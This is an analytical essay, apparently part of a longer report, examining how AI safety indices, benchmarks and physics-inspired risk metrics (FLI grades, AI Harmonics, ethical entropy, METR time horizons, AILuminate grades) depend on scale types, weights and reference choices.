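The institute also reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. When each company's grades are sorted from best to worst, Meta's summer grades match or beat its winter grades at every position, and xAI's match or trail. Meta's improvement and xAI's decline therefore hold under any coding, provided the reviewers applied the same standards in both editions. But xAI's fourth place in winter was doubtful. It led Z.ai by 1.17 to 1.12, with a better top grade (C against C-) but a worse fifth grade (F against D-). Only four of the seven neighbouring pairs in the winter ranking pass the sorted-letters test. Five companies were within 0.19 points of one another, and the coding could easily change their order.

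### Can unequal steps be justified?

A publisher could defend unequal steps by arguing that they reflect real differences in value. Researchers in information retrieval, who evaluate search engines, have debated a similar defence. One of their measures, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so it gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.33 for third.

In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) argue that measures of search quality such as reciprocal rank are typically not interval scales, because their values are not evenly spaced. The choice of spacing can reverse a comparison. Suppose search engine A places the first relevant result at positions 1 and 5 for two queries, and engine B places it at position 2 both times. A has the better mean reciprocal rank, 0.6 to 0.5, but if every position counts as an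 equal step, B is better, with an average position of 2 instead of 3.

Ferrante and colleagues used standard test collections to compare several popular measures with evenly spaced versions of them. They found that the original versions somewhat inflated the differences among measures. The correlations and significance tests led them to question which published findings in the field would still hold.

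In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) replies that the unequal spacing is deliberate. Moffat treats a list of search results as a category, and the measure assigns it a number for how useful it is to users. Moffat argues that usefulness can be on a ratio scale, so a score of 0.5 can mean half as useful as a score of 1, and that forcing the scores to be evenly spaced would make them less meaningful. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) objects that Moffat misunderstands interval scales and overlooks meaningfulness altogether. It adds that arguing only about which measures are interval scales may hold the field back.

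Moffat's defence works if the numbers match usefulness, which researchers could investigate by studying users. A publisher of a safety index could make the same defence, but would have to explain what the numbers represent. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, would have to argue that raising a company from F to D- achieves about twice as much as raising it from D- to D.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

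A publisher can avoid coding by ranking the systems on each test and combining the rankings. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call benchmarks that do this "ordinal" and those that combine numerical scores "cardinal". For eleven ordinal and seven cardinal benchmarks, they measured diversity, meaning how much the rankings differ across tasks, and sensitivity to irrelevant changes. Examples of irrelevant changes in the accompanying software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), are adding weak models and altering a metric in a way that shouldn't matter.

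Zhang and Hardt found that rankings from more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to such changes. This is a difficulty for safety indices because their publishers often want to cover very different risks. If all the tests agreed, the choice of formula would hardly matter, but there would also be little reason to combine them.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such problems in HELM MMLU, which reports several metrics for 23 language models on questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three models had these results:

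| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and answers count as better. A majority vote among the metrics ranks the models in a circle, as "worse on most hazards" did: GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, which beats GPT-3.5, which beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They found them by searching many combinations of metrics, so the figure shows how widely circles can occur but not how often a typical choice of metrics produces one.

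Averaging the ranks avoids circular rankings but, like adding them up, allows a new model to reverse the order of existing ones. On world history, Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a list of fifteen models. Llama-2 was less accurate than all fifteen but faster than Claude 3 Opus, which fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

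Majority voting works when the rankings have enough structure. One sufficient condition is that the models can be placed in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them this condition held for all 57 subjects. A publisher of a safety index could run the same check before combining rankings.

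The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade against absolute standards, so adding Mistral in summer did not automatically change any other company's score. Using only the rankings within each domain would also discard useful information. For example, xAI would win a majority vote among the domains against Z.ai because it ranks higher in two domains and lower in one, with three tied. That vote would not reflect the size of Z.ai's lead in Current Harms, where Z.ai has a C- and xAI an F.

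### Indicators and weights can matter more than scale type

Environmental indices for countries are older and more numerous than AI safety indices, so researchers can compare rankings from several publishers. Stevens et al. (2023), in *Composite environmental indices*, compared ten of these indices across 114 countries. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

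For 2018, the τ between the Environmental Performance Index and the ecological footprint per person was −0.48, so, ignoring ties, they ranked about 74% of country pairs in opposite orders. The indices disagreed mainly because they used different indicators. Rich countries did well on indices that included human health or policy, such as access to clean water, while poor countries did well on indices limited to the natural environment.

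The type of weighting did not explain the pattern. New Zealand and Niger reversed order between two indices whose weights both came from statistical analysis. On a rescaled ranking from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), New Zealand was at 21 on the first index and 90 on the second, while Niger was at 96 and then 2. Weights can still greatly affect rankings within one index. Stevens et al. cite a 2022 analysis of the Environmental Performance Index in which alternative weights would have moved 67 countries by at least 30 places, and 37 of those by at least 50.

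Errors in an index can also spread to conclusions about other things. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a strict law reduces AI incidents, and uses a safety index to allow for differences in how careful companies are. The model might be

y = α + βx* + γw + ε,

where y is the number of incidents, x* is a company's true carefulness, w is the strictness of the law it faces, and ε is everything else. Nobody can observe x*, so the researcher substitutes the index. If careful companies also tend to face stricter laws, and the index captures carefulness only partly, the estimate of γ will credit the law with some of the effect of carefulness.

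Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, prove that, except under special conditions, no weighted sum of indicators can guarantee accurate estimates of both β and γ, however large the sample. They call this a near-impossibility result. When w had no effect in their simulations, a standard test should have wrongly reported one in about 5% of runs. With an index that averaged standardised indicators, the test did so in 81% of runs in the worst setting they tried.

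They also examined whether community health predicted the change in the Republican vote between the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections across 429 congressional districts. They built 42 models by combining seven sets of health indicators with six ways of handling them. Depending on the model, a one-standard-deviation worsening in health was associated with anything from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 2.3.

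The choice of indicators made more difference than the method. Indicators of the causes of poor health, such as smoking and lack of insurance, gave positive estimates, while indicators of its results, such as early deaths, mostly gave negative ones. The Future of Life Institute's index has a similar division between its Safety Frameworks domain, which covers companies' published plans, and its Current Harms domain, which covers demonstrated outcomes. These two domains give conflicting orders for all five pairs whose overall order depends on the weights.

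Index construction doesn't always change the conclusion. When Millimet and Paloyo repeated an earlier study of political overconfidence, the main relationships kept the same sign whichever index they used. The estimated effect of news consumption on overconfidence stayed between 0.18 and 0.22. Its effect on ideology varied more, from 0.05 to 0.19, so even here the direction was more reliable than the size.

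### AI Harmonics, an index designed for ordinal data

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to avoid arbitrary severity numbers in *AI Harmonics*. Their index ranks categories of AI harm using 816 annotations of incidents from a public repository. Each annotation records the category of harm and the group affected. They order nine groups by severity, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9), and stress that only this order matters.

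For each category, they draw a curve through points whose horizontal position is the share of annotations involving groups up to rank k, and whose height is k/9. The score, called AIH, is the area under the curve. The group with rank j contributes a strip whose width is that group's share of annotations, fⱼ, and whose average height is (j − ½)/9. Adding the strips gives

AIH = Σ fⱼ × (j − ½)/9 = (mean rank − ½)/9.

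The index is therefore an average of equally spaced ranks, so it still relies on the assumption of equal spacing that Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. As they point out, changing the general public's severity from 9 to 10 has no effect, but only because the formula replaces the number the user enters with the group's rank.

The spacing also depends on how many groups are listed. Suppose half the incidents in one category affect artists (rank 1) and half affect governments (rank 8), while every incident in another category affects workers (rank 5). The mean ranks are 4.5 and 5, so the second category scores higher. Removing two groups that neither category affects, "subjects" (rank 2) and investors (rank 4), moves governments to rank 6 and workers to rank 3. The means become 3.5 and 3, so the first category scores higher. In the actual data, these two groups have few or no incidents in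 almost every category.

Political and economic harms have the highest AIH, at 0.85, and financial and business harms the lowest, at 0.51. These correspond to mean ranks of about 8.2 and 5.1. The ratio of the two scores, 1.7, doesn't measure relative severity. The score isn't purely ordinal either, because the order of two categories can depend on the spacing between ranks.

Vei and colleagues tested the ranking by randomly swapping neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times. The rankings of the harm categories remained correlated at 0.97 or above. Removing up to 80% of the annotations left the highest and lowest categories in place. These tests show that small changes in the order or the data matter little, but they never change the spacing between groups. The ranking also agrees closely with an older measure, the Criticality Index, but this is not independent support, because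 Vei and colleagues prove that each measure is a linear function of the other and so the two would agree on any data.

AIH measures the average position of the affected groups in the chosen order. It is also described as a measure of how concentrated harm is, but if every incident in a category affected artists, harm would be as concentrated as possible and AIH would be at its minimum, about 0.06. AIH doesn't account for how badly anyone was hurt either, so a minor harm to the general public counts for more than the death of a worker.

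It is better to compare the curves directly. A category passes the stochastic dominance test against another if its curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. If the curves cross, the publisher can leave the two categories unranked.

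## Do formulas borrowed from physics add meaning to a risk score?

AI Harmonics had to start from a severity ranking that had no unit. Several authors have borrowed formulas from physics, where quantities do have units, hoping to measure AI systems on a firmer basis than coded ratings.

Proponents of borrowing formulas from physics expect three benefits. First, a physical unit would give a regulator's limit the same meaning for every developer. Second, physical laws describe change over time, which a benchmark taken at a single moment does not. Third, an engineer who knows how fast a disturbance grows, and how strongly something counteracts it, can calculate whether a system will stay stable. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) makes all three arguments. Fadli writes that existing benchmarks can show whether a model is aligned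 with human goals, but not how fast it is drifting away from them or how close it is to a stability boundary.

Other papers claim less for what they borrow from physics. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) takes from thermodynamics the idea that AI systems become disordered unless outside constraints prevent it. It calls this an engineering principle rather than a physical law, and warns that equating the two would create false expectations of "precise measurement". A published score needs a scale, unlike an analogy that only suggests countermeasures.

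A formula can also work well outside physics. In 1948 Claude Shannon gave the name "entropy" to a measure of information with the same form as a formula in statistical mechanics. It needs no heat or molecules, because Shannon proved that it gives the smallest average number of bits that can encode the messages from a source. Four questions help to tell whether a borrowed formula has this kind of support:

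- Is each symbol tied to an operation, so that someone could measure it separately from the others?
- Does the quantity combine as the formula requires, in the way that the energies of two computing jobs add up?
- Is the unit more than a label, so that one unit represents a definite amount of the property readers care about?
- Does the formula predict anything that plain statistics would not?

### Ethical entropy

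Fadli proposes a "Second Law of Intelligence", under which an AI system's "ethical entropy" rises unless continuous "alignment work" counteracts it. To measure this entropy, Fadli sends a model the same prompt 100 times. A classifier, which is a smaller AI model trained on 1,500 hand-labelled responses, then puts each response into one of five classes: aligned help, misaligned help, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and off-topic. If pᵢ is the share of responses in class i, the ethical entropy is

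S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

This is Shannon's formula with natural logarithms, so S is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). S is 0 when all the responses are in one class and reaches its maximum of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, when the five classes are equally common.

Fadli used 100 prompts and four families of models. The less-aligned "base" versions averaged 0.70 nats, and the versions with more safety training averaged 0.12, or 83% less. Fadli suggests regulators could set a maximum of 0.2 nats.

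The formula contains no weight for harm, so it treats the five classes alike.

| Responses to one prompt | S in nats | Within the proposed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% aligned help | 0 | yes |
| 100% misaligned help | 0 | yes |
| 95% aligned help, 5% misaligned help | 0.199 | yes |
| 5% aligned help, 95% misaligned help | 0.199 | yes |
| 50% aligned help, 50% justified refusal | 0.693 | no |
| 20% in each of the five classes | 1.609 | no |

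Swapping the labels "aligned help" and "misaligned help" on every response in Fadli's study would leave every entropy unchanged. A model that always gives harmful help therefore gets the best possible score. One that answers a borderline request safely half the time and properly declines it the other half scores about as badly as the study's base models.

Fadli reports a correlation of 0.91 between entropies from the classifier's labels and entropies from human labels. This shows that the classifier sorts responses much as people do, but not that entropy tracks harm, because both sets of entropies come from the same formula.

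Safety training probably improved the models' behaviour, but it could also lower S just by making their responses more uniform. The share of misaligned responses would distinguish better behaviour from greater uniformity, and anyone who computes S already has that share. An operator could meet the 0.2 limit by setting the sampling temperature to zero. The model would then give nearly the same response to a prompt every time, and S would be close to 0 whether that response was safe or harmful.

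Entropy does have a ratio scale, for the same reason that rod length has one. If two systems respond independently, the entropy of their paired responses is the sum of their separate entropies. The 83% reduction in entropy is therefore meaningful as a measure of how widely responses spread over the classes.

S does not measure danger on such a scale, and it doesn't even rank models correctly by danger. Suppose a developer fixes half the responses of a model that always gave misaligned help. The model is now less harmful, but S has risen from 0 to 0.69 nats. If the only two classes are aligned and misaligned help, better behaviour lowers S only once fewer than half the responses are misaligned.

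The entropy also depends on the list of classes. When Fadli merged the five classes into three, the entropies fell by 0.15 to 0.22 nats. A developer could therefore use a coarser list to lower the entropy by roughly the amount of the proposed limit.

### Drift, alignment work and alarms

To describe change over time, Fadli writes

dS/dt = σ − γ,

where σ is the rate at which entropy would grow without correction and γ is the alignment work. Fadli takes σ from the drift of the base models, about 0.013 nats per step of interaction, and then finds γ by subtracting the drift of the safety-trained model from σ. For GPT-4 this gives 0.013 − 0.001 = 0.012. Since γ has no measurement of its own, the equation holds whatever the data are. James Joule could test whether work turns into heat in a fixed proportion because he measured the work from a falling weight and the heat with a thermometer.

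Fadli also gives a formula that relates σ to several properties of training, including the learning rate. But the experiment tested finished models, whose weights don't change as they respond, so the learning rate is zero and the formula gives a σ of zero instead of 0.013.

The reported rates are also hard to reconcile. At 0.013 nats per step, entropy would rise by 13 nats over the 1,000 simulated steps, but the maximum for five classes is 1.61. In Fadli's case study of a conversational system, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 nats per step. That is about 18 times slower than the general rate and below the 0.001 at which Fadli's monitoring system should raise an alert.

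Fadli's stability rule requires γ to exceed σ by at least 0.001. Since γ is σ minus the drift, entropy must keep falling by at least 0.001 nats per step. None of the four safety-trained models meets the rule, and none could for long, because a model that started at 0.12 nats would reach zero within 120 steps. Fadli also suggests that regulators require a γ of at least 0.01. A system that never drifted in the first place would fail that requirement, because its σ and γ would both be zero.

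The alarm is also too sensitive to sampling noise. It takes 50 responses to each new prompt and raises an alert if S differs from the previous value by more than 0.001. If all 50 responses to one prompt are in the same class and a single response to the next is in another, S goes from 0 to 0.098, which is 98 times the limit. Suppose a stable system gives aligned help 95% of the time and misaligned help 5% of the time. Two successive samples of 50 would contain different numbers of misaligned responses about 81% of the time, so chance would set off the alarm on about four prompts out of five. The published algorithm retrains the model after each alert. But it would never raise an alert about a system that gave harmful help to every prompt from the start, because S would stay at zero.

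Fadli is right that a single test can miss slow deterioration. A simpler monitor could plot the share of misaligned responses over time, with a confidence interval for each point. It would show the direction and size of any change, and could give more weight to the most harmful responses.

### Free energy as a preference formula

In thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy of a system is its average energy minus its temperature times its entropy. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, adapt this into a risk score for an AI agent's plans. A "gatekeeper" program simulates what each plan would lead to, and people with a stake in the result state which outcomes they prefer. If they express those preferences through a loss function, the score becomes

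G = β × (expected loss) ± H + a constant,

where H is an entropy-like term for uncertainty and β determines how much losses count against it.

There is a procedure for obtaining each part of the formula. The gatekeeper estimates expected loss and H from simulations, and Walters and colleagues calculate β from stakeholders' answers. Suppose losses range from zero to $10 million, and stakeholders consider the smallest loss 100 times as desirable as the largest. Then β is ln 100 divided by 10, or 0.46 per million dollars, so one nat of uncertainty counts as much as $2.2 million of expected loss. The inverse of β, which Walters and colleagues call a "preference temperature", is an exchange rate between uncertainty and expected loss that somebody chose, like the weights in a sum of indicators.

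The sign of H is also a choice, whereas physics fixes the sign of the entropy term. Walters and colleagues suggest adding H for safety-critical uses, so that uncertainty raises the risk score, and subtracting it in fields such as research, where exploration is valuable. Suppose plan A has an expected loss of $1 million and an H of 2 nats, while plan B has an expected loss of $2 million and an H of 1 nat. Without the constant, adding H gives A a score of 2.46 and B a score of 1.92, so A is rated riskier. Subtracting H gives A −1.54 and B −0.08, so B is rated riskier.

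The constant depends on which losses stakeholders consider, so the zero point is arbitrary. Once they fix β and the sign, differences between plans are meaningful, but ratios such as "twice the free energy" are not. Here the mathematics is useful as a rule for trading expected loss against uncertainty, even without the physical interpretation.

Walters and colleagues tested gatekeepers on a simulated highway and found that the gatekeepers made traffic safer even when few cars had them. This result supports looking ahead and intervening when the predicted risk is too high. To learn whether the entropy term helps, one would have to compare these gatekeepers with others that used expected loss alone.

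### Bits per joule

Some AI measures do use physical units. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures of energy efficiency. One is the number of new bits a system learns about its environment per joule. The other is the system's capacity to influence what it later senses, also in bits, divided by the energy this takes.

A joule is the same in every laboratory, but the number of bits learned per joule depends on what the laboratory counts. If a system learns a billion bits using a million joules, it gets 1,000 bits per joule. If the tester also counts 500,000 joules for cooling, the figure falls to 667. The number of bits depends on which features of the environment the benchmark treats as worth learning. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore describe the figures as "benchmark-relative rather than universal" and ask anyone who publishes them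 to state their conventions. When two systems face the same benchmark under the same conventions, it is meaningful to say that one learns twice as many bits per joule as the other.

Physics also provides a limit that statistics could not. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, this implies a ceiling of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule for a system that keeps reusing the same memory. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that the ceiling disappears if the tester lets the system use fresh blank memory without counting the energy needed to prepare it. A reported figure above the ceiling would therefore point to an accounting error. Current hardware is too far below the ceiling for it to help anyone choose between today's systems.

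These measures pass most of the tests that ethical entropy fails, but they measure efficiency rather than risk, so a system that learns to write malware with very little electricity would score well.

### Richter and Torino scales

Other authors borrow the appearance of a scientific scale without its formula. Charles Richter's 1935 earthquake magnitude scale is based on the logarithm of the largest swing on a standard seismograph, corrected for distance. One step up means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy. Readers of any scale like this can ask what quantity the logarithm is taken of.

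The statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, from the book *On the Edge* (2024), rates inventions from 1 to 10. A 7 is a leading invention of its decade, an 8 of its century and a 9 of its millennium. Inventions become about ten times rarer with each of these steps, so if the scale is a logarithm of anything, it is a logarithm of rarity. Earthquakes also become roughly ten times rarer with each magnitude, but seismologists discovered this by measuring the shaking and counting the earthquakes separately. Silver's scale defines these levels by rarity, and no instrument measures an invention's impact.

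We therefore don't know how much more impact each step on the scale represents. Suppose the number of inventions with an impact of at least x falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ. If a is 1, an invention that is ten times rarer has ten times the impact, but if a is 2, it has only 3.2 times the impact. Without an estimate of a, rating AI at 9 instead of 8 means only that it has more impact. The rating also doesn't show whether the effects are good or bad.

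The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, gives asteroids a number from 0 to 10 and a colour from white to red. The rating depends on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release, both of which astronomers can estimate from observations. In 2018, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a colour scale for global catastrophes modelled on it. Its six colours are based on the probability of a catastrophe in the next century, with adjustments for severity and other factors. They rated AI red and asteroids green. The colours rank risks by level of concern, but because of the adjustments, a reader cannot convert a colour back into a probability. The probability for AI also has to be estimated by judgement, since there is no orbit to calculate it from.

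Astronomers have a second scale, named after Palermo, that does take the logarithm of something definite. It uses

log₁₀(p / (f × T)),

where p is the probability of the collision, T is the number of years until it could happen, and f is the yearly rate of impacts at least as energetic. A value of 0 means that the collision is as likely as an equally large impact from any asteroid over the same period, and −2 means that it is 1% as likely. A publisher could build an AI version for harms with a known background rate, such as fraud. For a takeover by AI systems, there is no background rate to divide by.

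### A half-life for AI agents

One borrowing from physics makes a numerical prediction that test results can contradict. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared AI agents to radioactive atoms. An atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has lasted. Ord proposed that an agent similarly has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work that a task would take a person. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, its chance of completing a task of length t is

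P = 2^(−t/h).

The formula's symbols stand for quantities that METR had measured, and the probabilities combine as it requires. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success.

The model has only one adjustable number for each agent, so an agent's 50% horizon is enough to predict its horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

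Later figures fit the half-life model less well. The model implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, reports that they were four to six times shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons for more recent AI models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The predictions and ratios in this table are calculated from those horizons.

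| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon reported | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
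| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes | 0.18 |

All six ratios are well below 0.322, although the individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

The comparison is also somewhat indirect, because METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, and the reported 80% horizon therefore depends partly on the choice of curve. Under METR's formula, a ratio of 0.322 requires a slope β of about 1.22. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, estimated slopes for eleven frontier models, some on two versions of METR's tasks. All the slopes were below 1.22, and they imply ratios between 0.10 and 0.29.

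A standard statistical model with no physics in it fits the early data about as well as Ord's. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt at a task as a contest between agent and task, like a chess game between two rated players. If the task's strength is proportional to its length, the agent wins with probability h/(h + t). Like Ord's model, this one has one adjustable number per agent. The analogy with radioactivity made a testable prediction, a ratio of 0.322, but this model's prediction of 0.25 is closer to most of the later figures.

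Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the more general formula

P = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.15.

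The difference is much larger at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 99% horizon is nearly 9 minutes under the original model but about 31 seconds with a k of 0.6. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, yet gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. The data aren't enough to determine which is right, so a buyer who needs 99% reliability cannot get a trustworthy task length from any of these curves.

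### Why one half-life per agent is too few

The falling failure rate may come from differences between tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but its combined 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The agent usually fails the harder tasks early, so the tasks it still completes at longer lengths are mostly the easier kind.

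METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that a model's success rate can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at about another third. If all tasks had the same half-life, its chance of success on each of these would be between 40% and 63%. METR normally runs each task six times, so all six results would be expected to agree on at most about 7% of the tasks, far fewer than the two thirds observed.

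Zhao proves that a horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less is compatible with either a constant or a rising failure rate within every task. The low ratios are therefore evidence against each agent having a single half-life, but they don't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative, and Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs found no evidence that the failure rate falls within tasks. For some frontier models, it suggested that the rate rises.

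Even that reading assumes the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on two open models, using chains of simple arithmetic steps. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the same steps began a chain of 48. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling a chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for much of the drop. These are small models on an artificial task, and the results may differ on METR's software tasks. Still, these two models' chance of an early mistake depended on how much work was left, whereas an atom's chance of decaying in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it will be observed.

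## What pass marks and risk tiers require of a score

Deciding whether to approve an AI system requires much less from a score than working out how failures build up over a long task. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which an organisation sets a risk limit of 0.25, estimates a new system's risk score at 0.18 from tests and field data, and concludes that it can deploy the system.

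This verdict needs only an ordinal scale. If the organisation squares both the score and the limit, they become 0.0324 and 0.0625, and the system still passes. Any other increasing function applied to both gives the same verdict. Mistakes in ranking the acceptable systems don't change any verdict either, as long as every acceptable system scores below the limit and every unacceptable one scores above it.

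The 0.07 between the score and the limit is harder to interpret. Squaring both numbers changes the gap to 0.0301 and puts the score 48% below the limit instead of 28%. Lee and colleagues give the score no unit. If 0.18 is the probability of a serious accident within a year, a margin of 0.07 means that 100 such systems would have about seven fewer accidents a year than the limit allows. But if the score is an average of seven ratings coded 0, 0.5 and 1, moving one rating by one level changes the score by about 0.07. An expected-harm limit in dollars would make the margin clearer. But a unit alone isn't enough, since a model that always gives harmful help would pass Fadli's entropy limit of 0.2 nats.

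### Rules that need more than order

Many safety rules do more than compare one score with one limit.

| Rule | What the scale must support |
|---|---|
| The score is below a fixed limit | order |
| The median of several retests is below the limit | order |
| The system scores no worse than a reference system | order |
| The score is at least 0.05 below the limit | differences |
| The mean of several retests is below the limit | differences |
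| The score is 20% lower than last year's | ratios |
| The score is at most half the reference system's | ratios |
| A good result on one component offsets a bad one on another | a justified exchange rate between the components |

Suppose three retests give scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.42. Their mean is 0.24, so the system passes a limit of 0.25. If the scores and the limit are squared, the mean becomes 0.0755 and the limit 0.0625, so the system fails. If the limit applies to the median instead, the system passes with or without squaring.

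When scores have measurement error, a "no worse than the reference" rule also requires more than the order of the scores. No finite test can show that two systems are exactly equal, so statisticians usually test whether the new system is worse by less than a stated margin. Lee and colleagues list this method, called non-inferiority testing, among the uses of statistics in safety cases. Whoever chooses the margin has to explain what a difference of that size means.

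### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, combines a fixed limit with limits relative to a reference. It covers twelve hazards, including violent crimes, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 per hazard. A group of AI models judges the answers, and the tested system's score is its violation rate.

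Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how MLCommons converts this rate into a grade. It calculates

S* = system's violation rate / reference violation rate.

MLCommons sets the reference rate by finding the two safest "accessible" models, those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and taking the higher of their two rates. It does this for the whole test and for each hazard. The table shows two sets of the resulting version 1.0 boundaries, taken from *GPT-4o mini (API)*, an MLCommons report on one system.

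| Grade | Condition | Violation rate on weapons | Violation rate on hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | violation rate of 0.1% or less | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 0.1% to 12.2% | 0.1% to 5.6% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 12.2% to 36.6% | 5.6% to 16.7% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 36.6% to 73.2% | 16.7% to 33.3% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 73.2% or more | 33.3% or more |

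MLCommons's boundaries between Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor require a ratio scale, which a violation rate provides. They could not be set on an interval scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The limit for Excellent requires only that scores can be ranked.

The boundaries imply a reference rate of 24.4% for weapons and 11.1% for hate. A system that violates the rules on 35% of prompts for each hazard is therefore Good on weapons and Poor on hate, though few people would consider help with weapons less dangerous. The grades reflect how two small open models did on each hazard and don't account for how much harm a violation could do. The Very Good grade is also so wide that, on weapons, one system with that grade can have more than 100 times the violation rate of another.

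MLCommons describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety and also as the minimum acceptable level. A comparison with other models can support the first description, but a minimum acceptable level requires a separate argument about harm.

### When the reference changes

Suppose a system has a violation rate of 6% and the reference rate is 10%. The ratio of the two is 0.6, so the system's grade is Good. If safer small models bring the reference rate down to 4%, the ratio rises to 1.5 and the grade falls to Fair, although the system hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and consider the rising standard desirable. MLCommons ties each official score to a version and requires publishers to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

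The choice of reference already matters in the first results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems from 2024. Four received Very Good (including Claude 3.5 Sonnet), eight Good (including GPT-4o), two Fair and one Poor. None received Excellent.

Gemma 2 9b, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, was one of the systems rated Very Good. Its violation rate was at most half the reference rate, so it must have had the lower rate of the two reference models. If MLCommons had used Gemma's rate as the reference instead, every ratio would have at least doubled. Gemma would have been rated Good, and any system with a published ratio between 0.75 and 1.5 would have dropped from Good to Fair or Poor.

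MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1, released that February, and the grading scale has stayed the same. Gemma 2 9b is graded Good in French and Very Good in English, while Mistral Large with an output filter is graded Very Good in French and Good in English. The prompts differ between the languages, and the reference rates may differ too, so the grades alone don't show which language a system is safer in. MLCommons has also published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. It measures how far safety falls under attack. Violation rates can support this comparison because their differences have a fixed meaning.

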